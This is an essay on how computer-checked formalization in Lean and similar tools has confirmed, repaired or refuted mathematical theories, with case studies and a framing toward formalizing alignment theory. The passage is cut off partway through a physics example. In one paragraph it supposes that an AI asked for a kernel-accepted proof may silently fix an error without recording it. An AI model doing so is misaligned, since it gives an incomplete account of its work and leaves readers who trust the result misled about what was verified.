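# When computer-checked formalization has changed a mathematical theory, and what this means for formalizing alignment theory

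## What is a formalization, and what could it change in a theory?

A formalization is mathematics rewritten in a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step. It includes definitions and theorems as well as proofs, and can cover a single lemma or a whole theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists finished formalizations, including those of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, and Fermat's Last Theorem (finished in September 2026).

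Formalization exists because mathematicians use the word "proof" in two senses, which Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues distinguish in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*. A formal proof is a chain of deductions from axioms under fixed rules, while a working proof is "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". Most mathematicians believe that someone could, in principle, expand any good working proof into a formal one. A formalizer does this, and the theory may stay the same or may end up with different theorems, or even different concepts.

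### How a proof assistant works

The program that does the checking is called a proof assistant. The main ones are Lean, Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq (known as Coq until 2025). Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. Here is a complete piece of Lean. The lines that start with two dashes are comments for human readers.

```lean
-- DEFINITION. For a natural number n, "IsEven n" is a claim,
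def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  -- namely that some k exists with n equal to 2 times k.
  ∃ k, n = 2 * k

-- STATEMENT. Take any m and n; hm assumes m is even, hn assumes n is even.
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    -- Then m + n is even. The word "by" opens the proof.
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  -- PROOF. Since m is even, pick a number a with m = 2 * a.
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
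  -- Since n is even, pick a number b with n = 2 * b.
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  -- Offer a + b as the k we need; "omega" does the arithmetic.
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The word `omega` in the last line calls a tactic, a small program that searches for a proof, here one about whole-number arithmetic. Any proof the tactic finds goes to Lean's kernel, which only checks each step against the rules of logic. The Lean reference manual explains that a bug in a tactic does not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel would reject the faulty proof.

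The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) says that Lean's developers had a fix ready within the hour. An out-of-date copy of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, had also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. De Moura concludes that checking with two independent kernels still works, provided that both are up to date.

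Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that Lean's compiler and its logic gave different results for extracting part of a text string, which was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A standard command that lists the axioms behind a proof exposes the problem, because the list includes an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler.

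The example above starts from nothing, but most people build on a library of definitions and theorems that others have already formalized. Lean's library is Mathlib, which by Hales's figures holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. It still has large gaps. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) rated how hard it would be just to state in Lean the main theorem of each of the 207 papers that this leading journal published between 2020 and mid-2026. Mathlib already had every definition needed for 40 of the papers. For another 30, they judged that supplying the definitions would be a major research project.

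Big projects usually start from a blueprint, a detailed human-readable plan that splits the proof into small linked lemmas so that many people can work at once. Volunteers used one for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which checked a theorem by Peter Scholze. Another blueprint guided the formalization of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Software engineers formalized its lemmas one by one in a few free hours at the weekend, and a workshop in June 2025 completed the work, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. AI agents now work from blueprints too. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the blueprint given to the agents that formalized the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry.

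Formal proofs tend to be longer than the ordinary proofs they follow. The usual measure is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one. For the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives 43.1 million lines of Lean against roughly 15,000 printed pages, or nearly 2,900 lines per page. At fifty printed lines per page, the factor is roughly sixty. This is a crude estimate, and the number depends heavily on who or what wrote the code. Hales reports that an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions was about 500,000 lines long before pruning reduced it to 200,000.

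### What the kernel can judge

The kernel fully checks only one of the three things in the Lean example, the proof. For a definition or a statement, it checks that the expression is grammatical, roughly as a compiler would, but it can't check that the expression means what the author intended.

If the definition in the example had 3 in place of 2, Lean would still accept every later line, because the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three. Lean would mark the theorem `even_add_even` as proved, even though it would be about multiples of three rather than even numbers.

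Statements can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean for mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a statement. It is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will never accept a proof of it, so this error would be noticed. An unfaithful statement that can be proved is more dangerous, because only a human or AI reader who compares it with the original can catch the error. The Lean manual accordingly distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

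The kernel checks only the formal proof, not the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and released a Lean proof along with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but it does not verify the written argument. Such a mismatch can hide what a formalization changed. An AI system asked to produce a proof that the kernel accepts may fix an error in the written argument without recording the change, and the result will then seem to confirm the original argument.

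### Five outcomes and a test

Imagine a published theorem that every "steady" network eventually comes to rest. Someone formalizes it. Five things could happen:

- Confirmation: the kernel accepts the published argument, and steady networks come to rest as everyone thought.
- Repair: the argument overlooks networks with a single node, the formalizer adds two lines to cover them, and the theorem stands.
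- Refutation: one steady network turns out never to come to rest, so the theorem is false as stated.
- Redefinition: the proof needs only half of the definition of "steady", and people in the field adopt the shorter definition.
- New result: the work of filling a gap yields a limit on how long the network takes to settle, which nobody had known.

A single project can produce several of these changes, and the labels don't show how much each one matters. We can judge that by asking what a mathematician in the field would now say differently. The kernel can't answer this question, because it checks only whether a proof is correct. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, points out in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but of no interest.

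The test is most useful for refutations. Browning and colleagues stated the main theorems of 50 *Annals* papers in Lean, by hand and without proofs, then reviewed the statements and ran AI audits to look for mistakes. They list slips in the published versions of nine of the papers. A theorem of Manjul Bhargava on random polynomials is false as stated for degree 2. Another paper, by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao, omits the condition that a certain set must be nonempty. Read literally, several of these are refutations of theorems in one of the best journals in mathematics. But Browning and colleagues themselves call essentially all the slips trivial. Specialists already read the theorems with the missing condition in place, so the corrections would not change what they say, except perhaps in a footnote.

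It is also worth noticing that these slips surfaced before anyone had written a line of formal proof. Stating a theorem exactly was enough. (The audits found mistakes on the other side too, in the Lean versions of 11 further papers.)

### How often published proofs are wrong

A formalization can only find errors that are there. The figure people usually quote is that about a third of published mathematics papers contain one, and it rests on the reading of a single reviewer. George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California at Berkeley, wrote reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, a publication that reviews mathematical articles already in print. Bergman read the papers carefully and reported the mistakes. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport then went through the reviews and counted. These are the counts from Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, with percentages worked out from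 them:

| | First 51 reviews | All 84 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that report an error | 17 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| Reviews that report an incorrect result | 8 (16%) | 11 (13%) |

The gap between the two rows is important. For about ten years Lamport had told audiences that a third of papers contained incorrect *theorems*, and the 2019 note corrects this to an incorrect proof or theorem. In most of the flawed papers, Bergman did not report the result itself as wrong. Of the eight incorrect results in the first batch, two were wrong only because they relied on other papers that Bergman had also found incorrect.

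All the papers were in Bergman's specialty, the theory of rings, a branch of algebra, so they are not a random sample of mathematics. Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much, but has no data to support that opinion. The classification also required judgment, because Lamport counted a mistake as an error only if the author had believed the false statement, and had to guess what authors believed. Lamport takes some comfort from having reached the same total twice, about 25 years apart, but this is weaker support than it looks, because Lamport settled one borderline review so as to make the totals agree. Bergman presumably missed some errors, which would make the true rate for these papers higher. The claim in Lamport's part of the article by Bayer and colleagues, that about a third of *all* refereed papers contain significant errors, goes well beyond what 84 reviews in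 one specialty can support.

More recent evidence is even more limited, but it points the same way. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI systems to check a few dozen published papers. The systems flagged mistakes in five papers, all of them real, and some of the stated theorems had counterexamples. It is unknown how many mistakes the systems missed in the other papers. Readers using AI also now send the computer scientist Donald Knuth error reports on his textbooks so fast that, according to *Moratorium*, he has stopped looking at any that arrived after 25 November 2026 until updated lists of known errors are ready.

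Most such errors do little harm, but some spread. In 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about a class of functions on the complex plane, stating that each has at most one region of a certain self-contained kind. About half a century later Julien Duval noticed a flaw in the proof. Lasse Rempe and Dave Sixsmith then showed that a key step fails even for the simple function e^z + z, so nobody can repair the proof along its original lines. By then other papers depended on the theorem, and several had borrowed and generalized the faulty method. When Bayer and colleagues described the case in January 2024, Baker's result was an open question again. The discovery changed what specialists in the field could claim, but a human reader made it without a proof assistant.

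At face value, Bergman's rates imply that a theory spread over thirty papers has about ten with an error and about four with a false result. We should therefore expect any sizeable formalization to find some errors, and finding them is little evidence of whether the work was worth doing. Castillo-Ramirez also argues that mathematicians usually do not need a full formal certificate, since they can confirm a concrete counterexample in minutes. Cheap AI checks may well catch many of the errors that a formalization would, but they give no assurance about the papers in which they find nothing, and they do not lead anyone to rebuild the definitions.

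### Decision theory and infra-Bayesianism

Decision theory is the study of what an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed it mostly with people in mind, who are separate from the problems they face. An AI system may be part of its own decision problem. Other programs could read its code, run copies of it or predict its choice before it makes one, and it might have to reason about later versions of itself. Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI alignment that looks for a mathematical theory of agents, want a decision theory that covers such cases. They hope to use it to predict how a very capable system would behave and which designs would remain under human control.

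Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about learning and deciding in a world too complicated for the agent to describe in full. Standard accounts of rational learning usually assume that the truth is on the agent's list of hypotheses. This may not hold for a real system, because the world contains the system and is larger than it. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the agent may leave some questions entirely open, and it plans for the worst case among the answers it has not ruled out. Alignment researchers want the theory as a foundation for proofs that a learning system will act acceptably even where its picture of the world is incomplete. Kosoy and Appel first presented much of it in long posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Unlike the papers on Bergman's desk, these posts had not passed journal refereeing.

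## When did formalization only confirm what was believed?

The best-known formalizations deal with theorems very unlike the material in Kosoy and Appel's posts. Mathematicians had known these theorems for years, nearly all of them believed the proofs, and a first-year student could understand what each theorem claims. Formalization confirmed the theorem in all four cases here, but the cases differ considerably in how much of the original proof survived and what people gained from the work.

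| Theorem | First proof | Formal proof | Proof assistant | Made by | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1976 | 2005 | Coq | Georges Gonthier's team | over 50,000 lines |
| Odd order theorem | 1963 | 2012 | Coq | Gonthier and 14 co-authors, in six years | 150,000 lines |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | HOL Light and Isabelle | Thomas Hales and 21 co-authors, in about 20 work-years | 500,000 lines |
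| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1995 | August 2026 | Lean | dozens of Claude agents, in 11 days | 13 million lines |

### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this with a computer program that worked through more cases than a person could check. Other mathematicians later simplified the program to under 3,000 lines, and Gonthier started his formal proof from their version. The blogger ezyang (2012) dates the formal proof to 2005, and Gonthier published an account of it in 2008.

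Kevin Buzzard argues in *What is the point of computers?* (2021) that Gonthier's Coq proof of the four colour theorem is more trustworthy than Appel and Haken's earlier computer proof. Appel and Haken wrote their code for a single job and few people used it, so a bug could easily have survived. Many unrelated projects rely on Coq, so a bug that let it accept a false theorem would probably come to light in one of them. Gonthier's code also states why the machine should do what it does, so that a different program can check the reasons, as he explains in a passage reprinted in Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*.

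Gonthier did change how the proof represents a map. Arguments about drawings rely on what people can see, which a proof assistant can't use. Gonthier instead used hypermaps, which represent a map as a finite set of "darts", one for each corner of each region, with three rules for moving between them. The first rule moves to the next dart around a region, the second to the next dart around a point where regions meet, and the third to the dart at the other end of a border. Applying all three in turn leads back to the starting dart. The four colour theorem can be stated without darts, so its meaning didn't change, but Hales later used hypermaps for the Kepler conjecture.

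### The odd order theorem

Groups are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means roughly that it can be built in stages from the simplest groups. Their proof took about 250 technical pages and started the effort to classify all the building blocks of finite groups.

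*A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues, describes six years of work on formalizing the theorem. According to *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the team worked mainly from two systematic expositions rather than the 1963 paper, so other people had already tidied up the argument. Only about 40,000 of the 150,000 lines prove the theorem itself. The rest is a library covering such subjects as linear algebra and Galois theory. According to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015), the whole script contains some 13,000 theorems and is almost three times the size of the script for the four colour theorem.

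Gonthier and colleagues report no correction to the theorem or its proof in their abstract. They do report that the formal proof is constructive, meaning that it never proves something exists merely by deriving a contradiction from its absence. This adds to what we know about the logic the theorem needs, but not to what we know about groups.

Opinions differed on the value of the exercise. Hales, in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), thought nothing else from the formal proof community compared with it "in splendor", but ezyang doubted it would matter much to many working mathematicians. Buzzard took it as evidence that proof assistants could now handle mathematics on this scale, which seems right, and the libraries were a lasting gain.

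Nie and colleagues have since used AI agents to build a second formal proof of the odd order theorem, in Lean, in about seven months. It is part of a development of more than 994,000 lines that covers much more than this theorem. They recorded defects in the books and papers they worked from, but the theorem held again.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998 that combined a long text with three large bodies of computer calculation. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years, partly through a three-year seminar. Every specific claim they tested was essentially correct, but they could not check every step. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that they "became exhausted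 and quit". The full proof was published nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification.

Hales had by then decided to go around the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, text and programs alike. The statement they set out to prove is short. Take balls of radius 1 and let V be the set of their centres, so that any two centres are at least 2 apart. Then for every such V there is a constant c such that, for every radius r ≥ 1,

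number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the factor π/√18, about 0.74, is the share of space the balls fill. The term cr² allows for balls near the container's edge, and it matters less as the container grows.

#### What was wrong with the 1998 proof

Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report correcting hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text. To simplify the regions around a ball, Hales had moved groups of points rigidly, without changing the quantities that mattered, until every region was bounded by a simple polygon. In the 1998 argument, he overlooked the possibility that a nearby point might block a moving group. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of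 the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, took about thirteen pages to show that this never happens. The original claim was right but its justification was incomplete, so the revision repaired the proof without changing the claim. Hales's team noticed the gap while preparing the blueprint, when the formalization of the text had barely begun.

Their 2009 list of errata runs to about three more pages. Most entries are trivial, such as 0.2274 printed for 0.02274. At least one is more serious, because a lemma wrongly stated that a bound followed directly from an earlier theorem. The correction needed a new geometric argument and several new computer calculations.

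The programs had faults too. One of them, written in Java, listed every pattern in which balls could surround a central ball in a counterexample, so that other programs could rule the patterns out one by one. Extra patterns on the list would do no harm, but a missing one would make the proof incomplete. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rebuilt the program in Isabelle and proved that its list was complete. The original list of 5,128 patterns included duplicates and patterns that did not belong, and the verified list had 2,771. The formalization also exposed a bug in the part of the Java program that exploited symmetry. By luck, the 1998 calculation had never executed the faulty lines, but the calculation for an early draft of the revised proof did, and it missed two patterns.

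#### A different proof of the same theorem

Hales divides formalizers into "scribes", who copy a proof faithfully, and "revisionists", who overhaul it, and considers himself a revisionist. The detailed write-up of the 1998 argument had grown to nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared that it would reach 1,000. Much of the length came from the complicated cells into which the proof divided space. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a different way of dividing it, with rules that were easier to formalize. Hales adopted Marchal's cells, which made the text much shorter but added cases and made the calculations longer. He also replaced planar graphs with Gonthier's hypermaps. The proof relies on about a thousand inequalities that computers check, and by the end Hales had replaced all the inequalities from 1998.

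The final check therefore covers a different proof, and Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original text or its code. An inequality at the centre of the new proof also helped to settle two other open problems in geometry, Bezdek's strong dodecahedral conjecture and Fejes Tóth's contact conjecture. It is hard to say how much credit formalization deserves for this. Marchal's cells came out of ordinary research, and Hales might have adopted them anyway, but he says the length of the detailed text made the old cells unworkable.

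Flyspeck had three of the five outcomes, since it confirmed the theorem, repaired the proof, and contributed to new results. The important change in what geometers say about the Kepler conjecture is that they no longer have to add that the referees gave up. At least three groups have rerun all parts of the verification, including roughly 5,000 processor-hours of work on the inequalities. The list of patterns is verified in Isabelle and everything else in HOL Light, and the statement that joins them was translated by hand. In his retrospective, Hales still calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

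### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to close with Richard Taylor's help. The corrected proof appeared in 1995. It runs to several thousand pages when everything it relies on is written out.

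Buzzard holds a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, by reducing the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In April 2026, in the talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, he told a workshop in Exeter that he could see no path to formalizing the whole proof by 2029. The obstacle was that Mathlib lacked definitions of many intricate objects that the proof uses. He challenged the builders of AI systems to start with a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in a 150-page paper in 1977.

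Four months later, Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in full, including the case of Mazur's theorem that the proof requires.

#### The eleven days

The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that groups of Claude agents made some early progress, then lost track of where the project stood and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that built the tool that solved the problem, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

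The tool was Prove2Me, a platform that Shuze Chen and colleagues describe in *Prove2Me* (2026). It keeps every statement in one shared graph, which links each theorem to the statements its proof relies on. An agent can prove a theorem assuming those statements, while other agents work on proving them. Anyone can see which statements are still unproved, and when the last one beneath a theorem is proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so that agents can find and reuse it.

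Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the successful run, which began on 7 August 2026. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents planned to spend another one to three weeks on Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. At 10 p.m. on 17 August they proved the last open statement, and the theorem at the top of the graph followed within seconds. The agents had proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

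Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. One false lemma got past a reviewing agent, but a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The agents had written these false statements themselves, so the mistakes do not count as errors in the literature.

The run used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text a language model produces. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates their cost at $300,000, based on the public price of a comparable model. The model used was internal, so the true cost is unknown.

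#### The proof and its checks

Claude followed a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The proof starts by assuming that a solution exists for some prime exponent and using it to build an elliptic curve, a type of cubic curve. Mazur's theorem rules out one way this curve could be degenerate. Wiles's argument then matches the curve to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Finally, a theorem of Kenneth Ribet leads to a modular form of a type so restricted that none exists, which is a contradiction. According to Buzzard, this argument covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller ones.

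Anthropic's team recompiled everything outside the platform. A comparison tool confirmed that the statement was the intended one, and nanoda, the independent checker, accepted every declaration. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not rely on the compiler fault that Trail of Bits exploited. Buzzard also compiled the code and had an agent extract every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read those hundred or so lines and found only a harmless convenience.

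#### "Adds nothing"

Buzzard writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post published with the announcement, that as he understands the argument, the formalization faithfully follows the early literature and "adds nothing". He was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct, and most number theorists were entirely sure.

He was enthusiastic about formalization itself. If AI agents can work through thousands of pages in 11 days, he expects mathematicians to start formalizing new research as it appears, which would make refereeing far less painful. Some papers in his field rely on results that are only "known to the experts", and formalizing those papers would show exactly what they assume. He also wants to learn whether his worries about the Langlands program, a large body of modern number theory, are justified.

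The verdict is probably right about the theorem, but it is harder to know whether the agents found errors in the literature. Anthropic removed their working notes from the published files, and hardly anyone will read 13 million lines of code, so if the agents fixed an error without reporting it, the fix could easily go unnoticed. Buzzard's slower project did find an error in the literature on divided powers, an algebraic tool. The intermediate theorems are also narrower than their names suggest. Anthropic advises in its documentation against citing its versions of Mazur's or Ribet's theorem as formalizations of the general results.

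### Why the theorems survived

Readers had already found the errors that mattered most. The gap in Wiles's proof was the kind of error a formalization should expose, but a human reviewer found it 33 years earlier. Feit and Thompson's proof had circulated for over four decades, and specialists had rewritten it, before Gonthier's team began formalizing it.

Mathematicians also already agreed on what a finite group or a ball is, so formalizers had little reason to change the concepts in the statements. Short formal statements about familiar objects are easy to compare with the originals. Hales and colleagues proved a list of basic facts about π, square roots and distance so that readers could see that the formal definitions had the intended meaning.

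People also chose these theorems partly because they expected to succeed. In two slides of his April talk, headed "Formalization as publicity stunt", Buzzard says the community has always picked targets that look impressive but are within reach of its tools, such as the odd order theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the four colour theorem. He considers these essentially elementary proofs about elementary objects. He saw AI companies doing the same in early 2026, with projects whose definitions were either in Mathlib or easy to write. Fermat's Last Theorem was a harder choice, because Claude had to build much of the missing theory, but almost nobody doubted that it was true.

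This selection limits what we can infer about other mathematics from the four successes. If someone is already 99.9% sure of a theorem, a formal proof can raise their confidence by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Even if a third of ordinary papers contain an error, as Bergman's reviews suggest, formalization would very likely confirm four theorems that people already trusted this much.

The Kepler conjecture is a partial exception. Hales chose to formalize his proof because the referees had failed to settle whether it was correct. He points out that, unlike projects that formalize polished second-generation proofs, his dealt with a newly announced one. It was also the project that changed its proof the most. We cannot tell from one case how much of this was due to the lack of readers rather than to the proof's unusual length and its dependence on computers, but of the four projects,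 it is the closest to infra-Bayesianism.

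## When did it find errors, and how serious were they?

The three errors in this section come from papers with fewer readers than Fermat's Last Theorem: one in algebra (1965), one in geometry (2013) and one in particle physics (2006). In each case the people formalizing the paper wanted its result for a library they were building and weren't looking for mistakes.

### Roby's divided powers

The expression xⁿ/n! appears throughout calculus, for instance in the series for eˣ. Many of the rings that number theorists work in don't allow division by n!. (A ring is a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the whole numbers.) In the 1950s Henri Cartan found a way to do without the division. A divided power structure is a family of functions γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, defined on part of a ring, that follow the rules xⁿ/n! would follow. One of the rules is

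γₘ(x) · γₙ(x) = (m+n)!/(m! n!) · γₘ₊ₙ(x)

which is what we get by multiplying xᵐ/m! by xⁿ/n!.

Algebraic geometers needed these functions because integrating a polynomial creates denominators. For example, the integral of Tⁿ is Tⁿ⁺¹/(n+1). Alexander Grothendieck suggested working in an algebra where every Tⁿ/n! makes sense, and Pierre Berthelot followed this suggestion when he developed crystalline cohomology. Crystalline cohomology is one of the many tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025, *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean*).

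Norbert Roby gave a general construction that starts with a ring R and a module M over it, which is like a vector space with coefficients from R. He introduced a symbol x^[n] for each x in M and each n, and imposed only the rules that divided powers must satisfy. This gives the universal divided power algebra, Γ_R(M). The algebra is easy to define, but showing that it has divided powers is much harder. The rules determine what γₙ does to an element once that element is written as a sum of products. But the same element can be written this way in many different forms, and it isn't obvious that they all give the same answer.

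Roby's 1965 proof transfers divided powers from one ring to another, so he needed to know what happens to Γ when the coefficients change from R to another ring S. Write S ⊗ M for M with its coefficients extended to S. In 1963 Roby had correctly proved that

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) is isomorphic to Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

In the proof of Lemma 8 of the 1965 paper, he quoted this as

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) is isomorphic to Γ_S(M).

The misquoted version fails even for the symbols with n = 1, where it would make S ⊗ M the same as M. If R is the real numbers and S and M are both the complex numbers, then S ⊗ M has dimension 2 over the complex numbers, while M has dimension 1. Roby used the false isomorphism to give Γ_S(M) its divided powers, so the proof of the lemma fails. Chambert-Loir (2025) says in *Sur la formalisation des puissances divisées* that the proof makes no sense.

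Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found the error in the divided powers literature mentioned earlier while formalizing the construction in Lean, at Buzzard's suggestion. Algebraists routinely treat isomorphic objects as equal, and Roby did so too, in one place putting an equals sign between two differently constructed rings. A reader used to skipping over such identifications could easily overlook a missing "S ⊗" as well. For the formalization, described in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (2025), they had to write out every such identification in Lean.

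They repaired the proof by generalizing the argument of a later lemma in the same paper, and Chambert-Loir says the new proof is simpler. The new proof starts from a ring of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, large enough to map onto R. The fractions of these polynomials form a field where division by n! is possible, so divided powers exist there. The proof then restricts these divided powers to the polynomials and carries them down to R and M, checking that they stay well defined. In 2025 the Lean version still assumed as an axiom one of Roby's other theorems, about modules that have a basis.

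This is a mild repair. Roby had published a second proof in 1968, and a 1978 book by Berthelot and Arthur Ogus sketches an argument that avoids the faulty step. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández call that argument satisfying, but Bernstein's *Proof errors* describes a post by Buzzard that alludes to errors in the book too. Number theorists, who had mostly treated the construction as a black box, can continue to do so.

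### Shchur's bound

The second error concerns the Morse lemma, a basic fact about hyperbolic spaces. These are spaces in which distances behave roughly as they do in a tree, and a number δ measures how far the space departs from one. A geodesic is a shortest path between two points. A quasi-geodesic is a path f that may wander, within limits set by two numbers λ and C:

|y − x|/λ − C ≤ distance from f(x) to f(y) ≤ λ|y − x| + C

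The Morse lemma bounds the distance between a quasi-geodesic and the geodesic with the same endpoints. The bound depends on λ, C and δ but not on the length of the path. Mathematicians had given many proofs, with different bounds. Shchur (2013), in *A quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, claimed a bound of Kλ²(C + δ), with K about 37,700, and gave an example to show that only the constant could be improved.

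The proof depends on an inequality about a decreasing sequence of numbers Xᵢ:

sum of e^(−Xᵢ) · (Xᵢ₋₁ − Xᵢ) ≤ area under the curve e^(−t) from 0 to infinity

Each term on the left is the area of a rectangle whose base is the interval from Xᵢ to Xᵢ₋₁ and whose height is that of the curve at Xᵢ, the left end. The curve falls from left to right, so each rectangle extends above it and the inequality points the wrong way. For example, if the sequence drops from 10 to 0 in one step, the sum is 10, but the whole area under the curve is 1. The inequality would have been correct if the heights had been taken at the right end.

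Sébastien Gouëzel noticed the mistake while building a library on hyperbolic spaces in Isabelle. He and Shchur then worked out a correction together. Gouëzel and Shchur (2018), in *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, keep the overall strategy but replace the failed step with a more involved argument. They show that each point of the quasi-geodesic lies within

K₀ + K₁(1 − e^(−K₂L))

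of the geodesic, where L is the length of the interval on which f is defined and the three constants do not depend on L. The proof is by induction. It replaces the path with a shorter piece of itself, for which the bound already holds, and shows that the extra distance is no more than the formula allows. The formula never exceeds K₀ + K₁, so the bound holds for paths of any length.

The corrected theorem has the same form as Shchur's, with a constant of 92 instead of 37,700. The constant is smaller partly because Shchur had not tried to minimize his, but Gouëzel and Shchur give much of the credit to the formalization. They could tighten one estimate and see at once whether the rest of the proof still checked in Isabelle. They could also be sure they had not forgotten a special case, which made the tedious work worthwhile. The simplified proof they wrote for human readers gives a larger constant,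 2,460.

The Isabelle formalization also exposed a smaller omission. A standard lemma for smoothing out quasi-geodesics holds only if the endpoints are far enough apart, and mathematical texts mostly leave this condition out. The condition is met whenever anyone uses the lemma, so the omission caused no errors.

The repair also produced a new result, the better constant. The Morse lemma itself was never in doubt, because other proofs existed. But the sharp bound had no proof for about six years, and anyone who relied on it during that time was relying on a true but unproved statement. Gouëzel and Shchur published the correction in June 2019 in the *Journal of Functional Analysis*, where the original had appeared.

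### The two Higgs doublet model

In the third case, the theorem itself was false. The Standard Model of particle physics contains one Higgs doublet, which is a pair of complex numbers at each point of space and time. A popular extension has two, Φ₁ and Φ₂. Their potential V gives the energy for each choice of Φ₁ and Φ₂. Physicists need V to be stable (bounded from below), meaning that it never drops below some fixed number, because otherwise there would be no state of lowest energy. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem about which potentials are stable, and it became a standard reference.

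In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), Joseph Tooby-Smith writes that adding the original paper to Physlib, a Lean library for physics, was meant to be "a tick-box exercise". He chose the paper because its mathematical style made it seem easy to formalize and likely to be correct. He wrote the formalization without extensive use of AI.

The early steps of the paper were fine. They describe the two doublets by an overall size K₀ and a direction k = (k₁, k₂, k₃), which is a point in a solid ball of radius 1. For K₀ greater than zero, the potential becomes

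V = K₀ · J₂(k) + K₀² · J₄(k)

where J₂ comes from the terms of second degree in the fields and J₄ from the terms of fourth degree. The 2006 paper then claims that V is stable exactly when every direction k passes a test, which Tooby-Smith calls condition C. Either J₄(k) must be positive, or J₄(k) must be zero and J₂(k) must not be negative.

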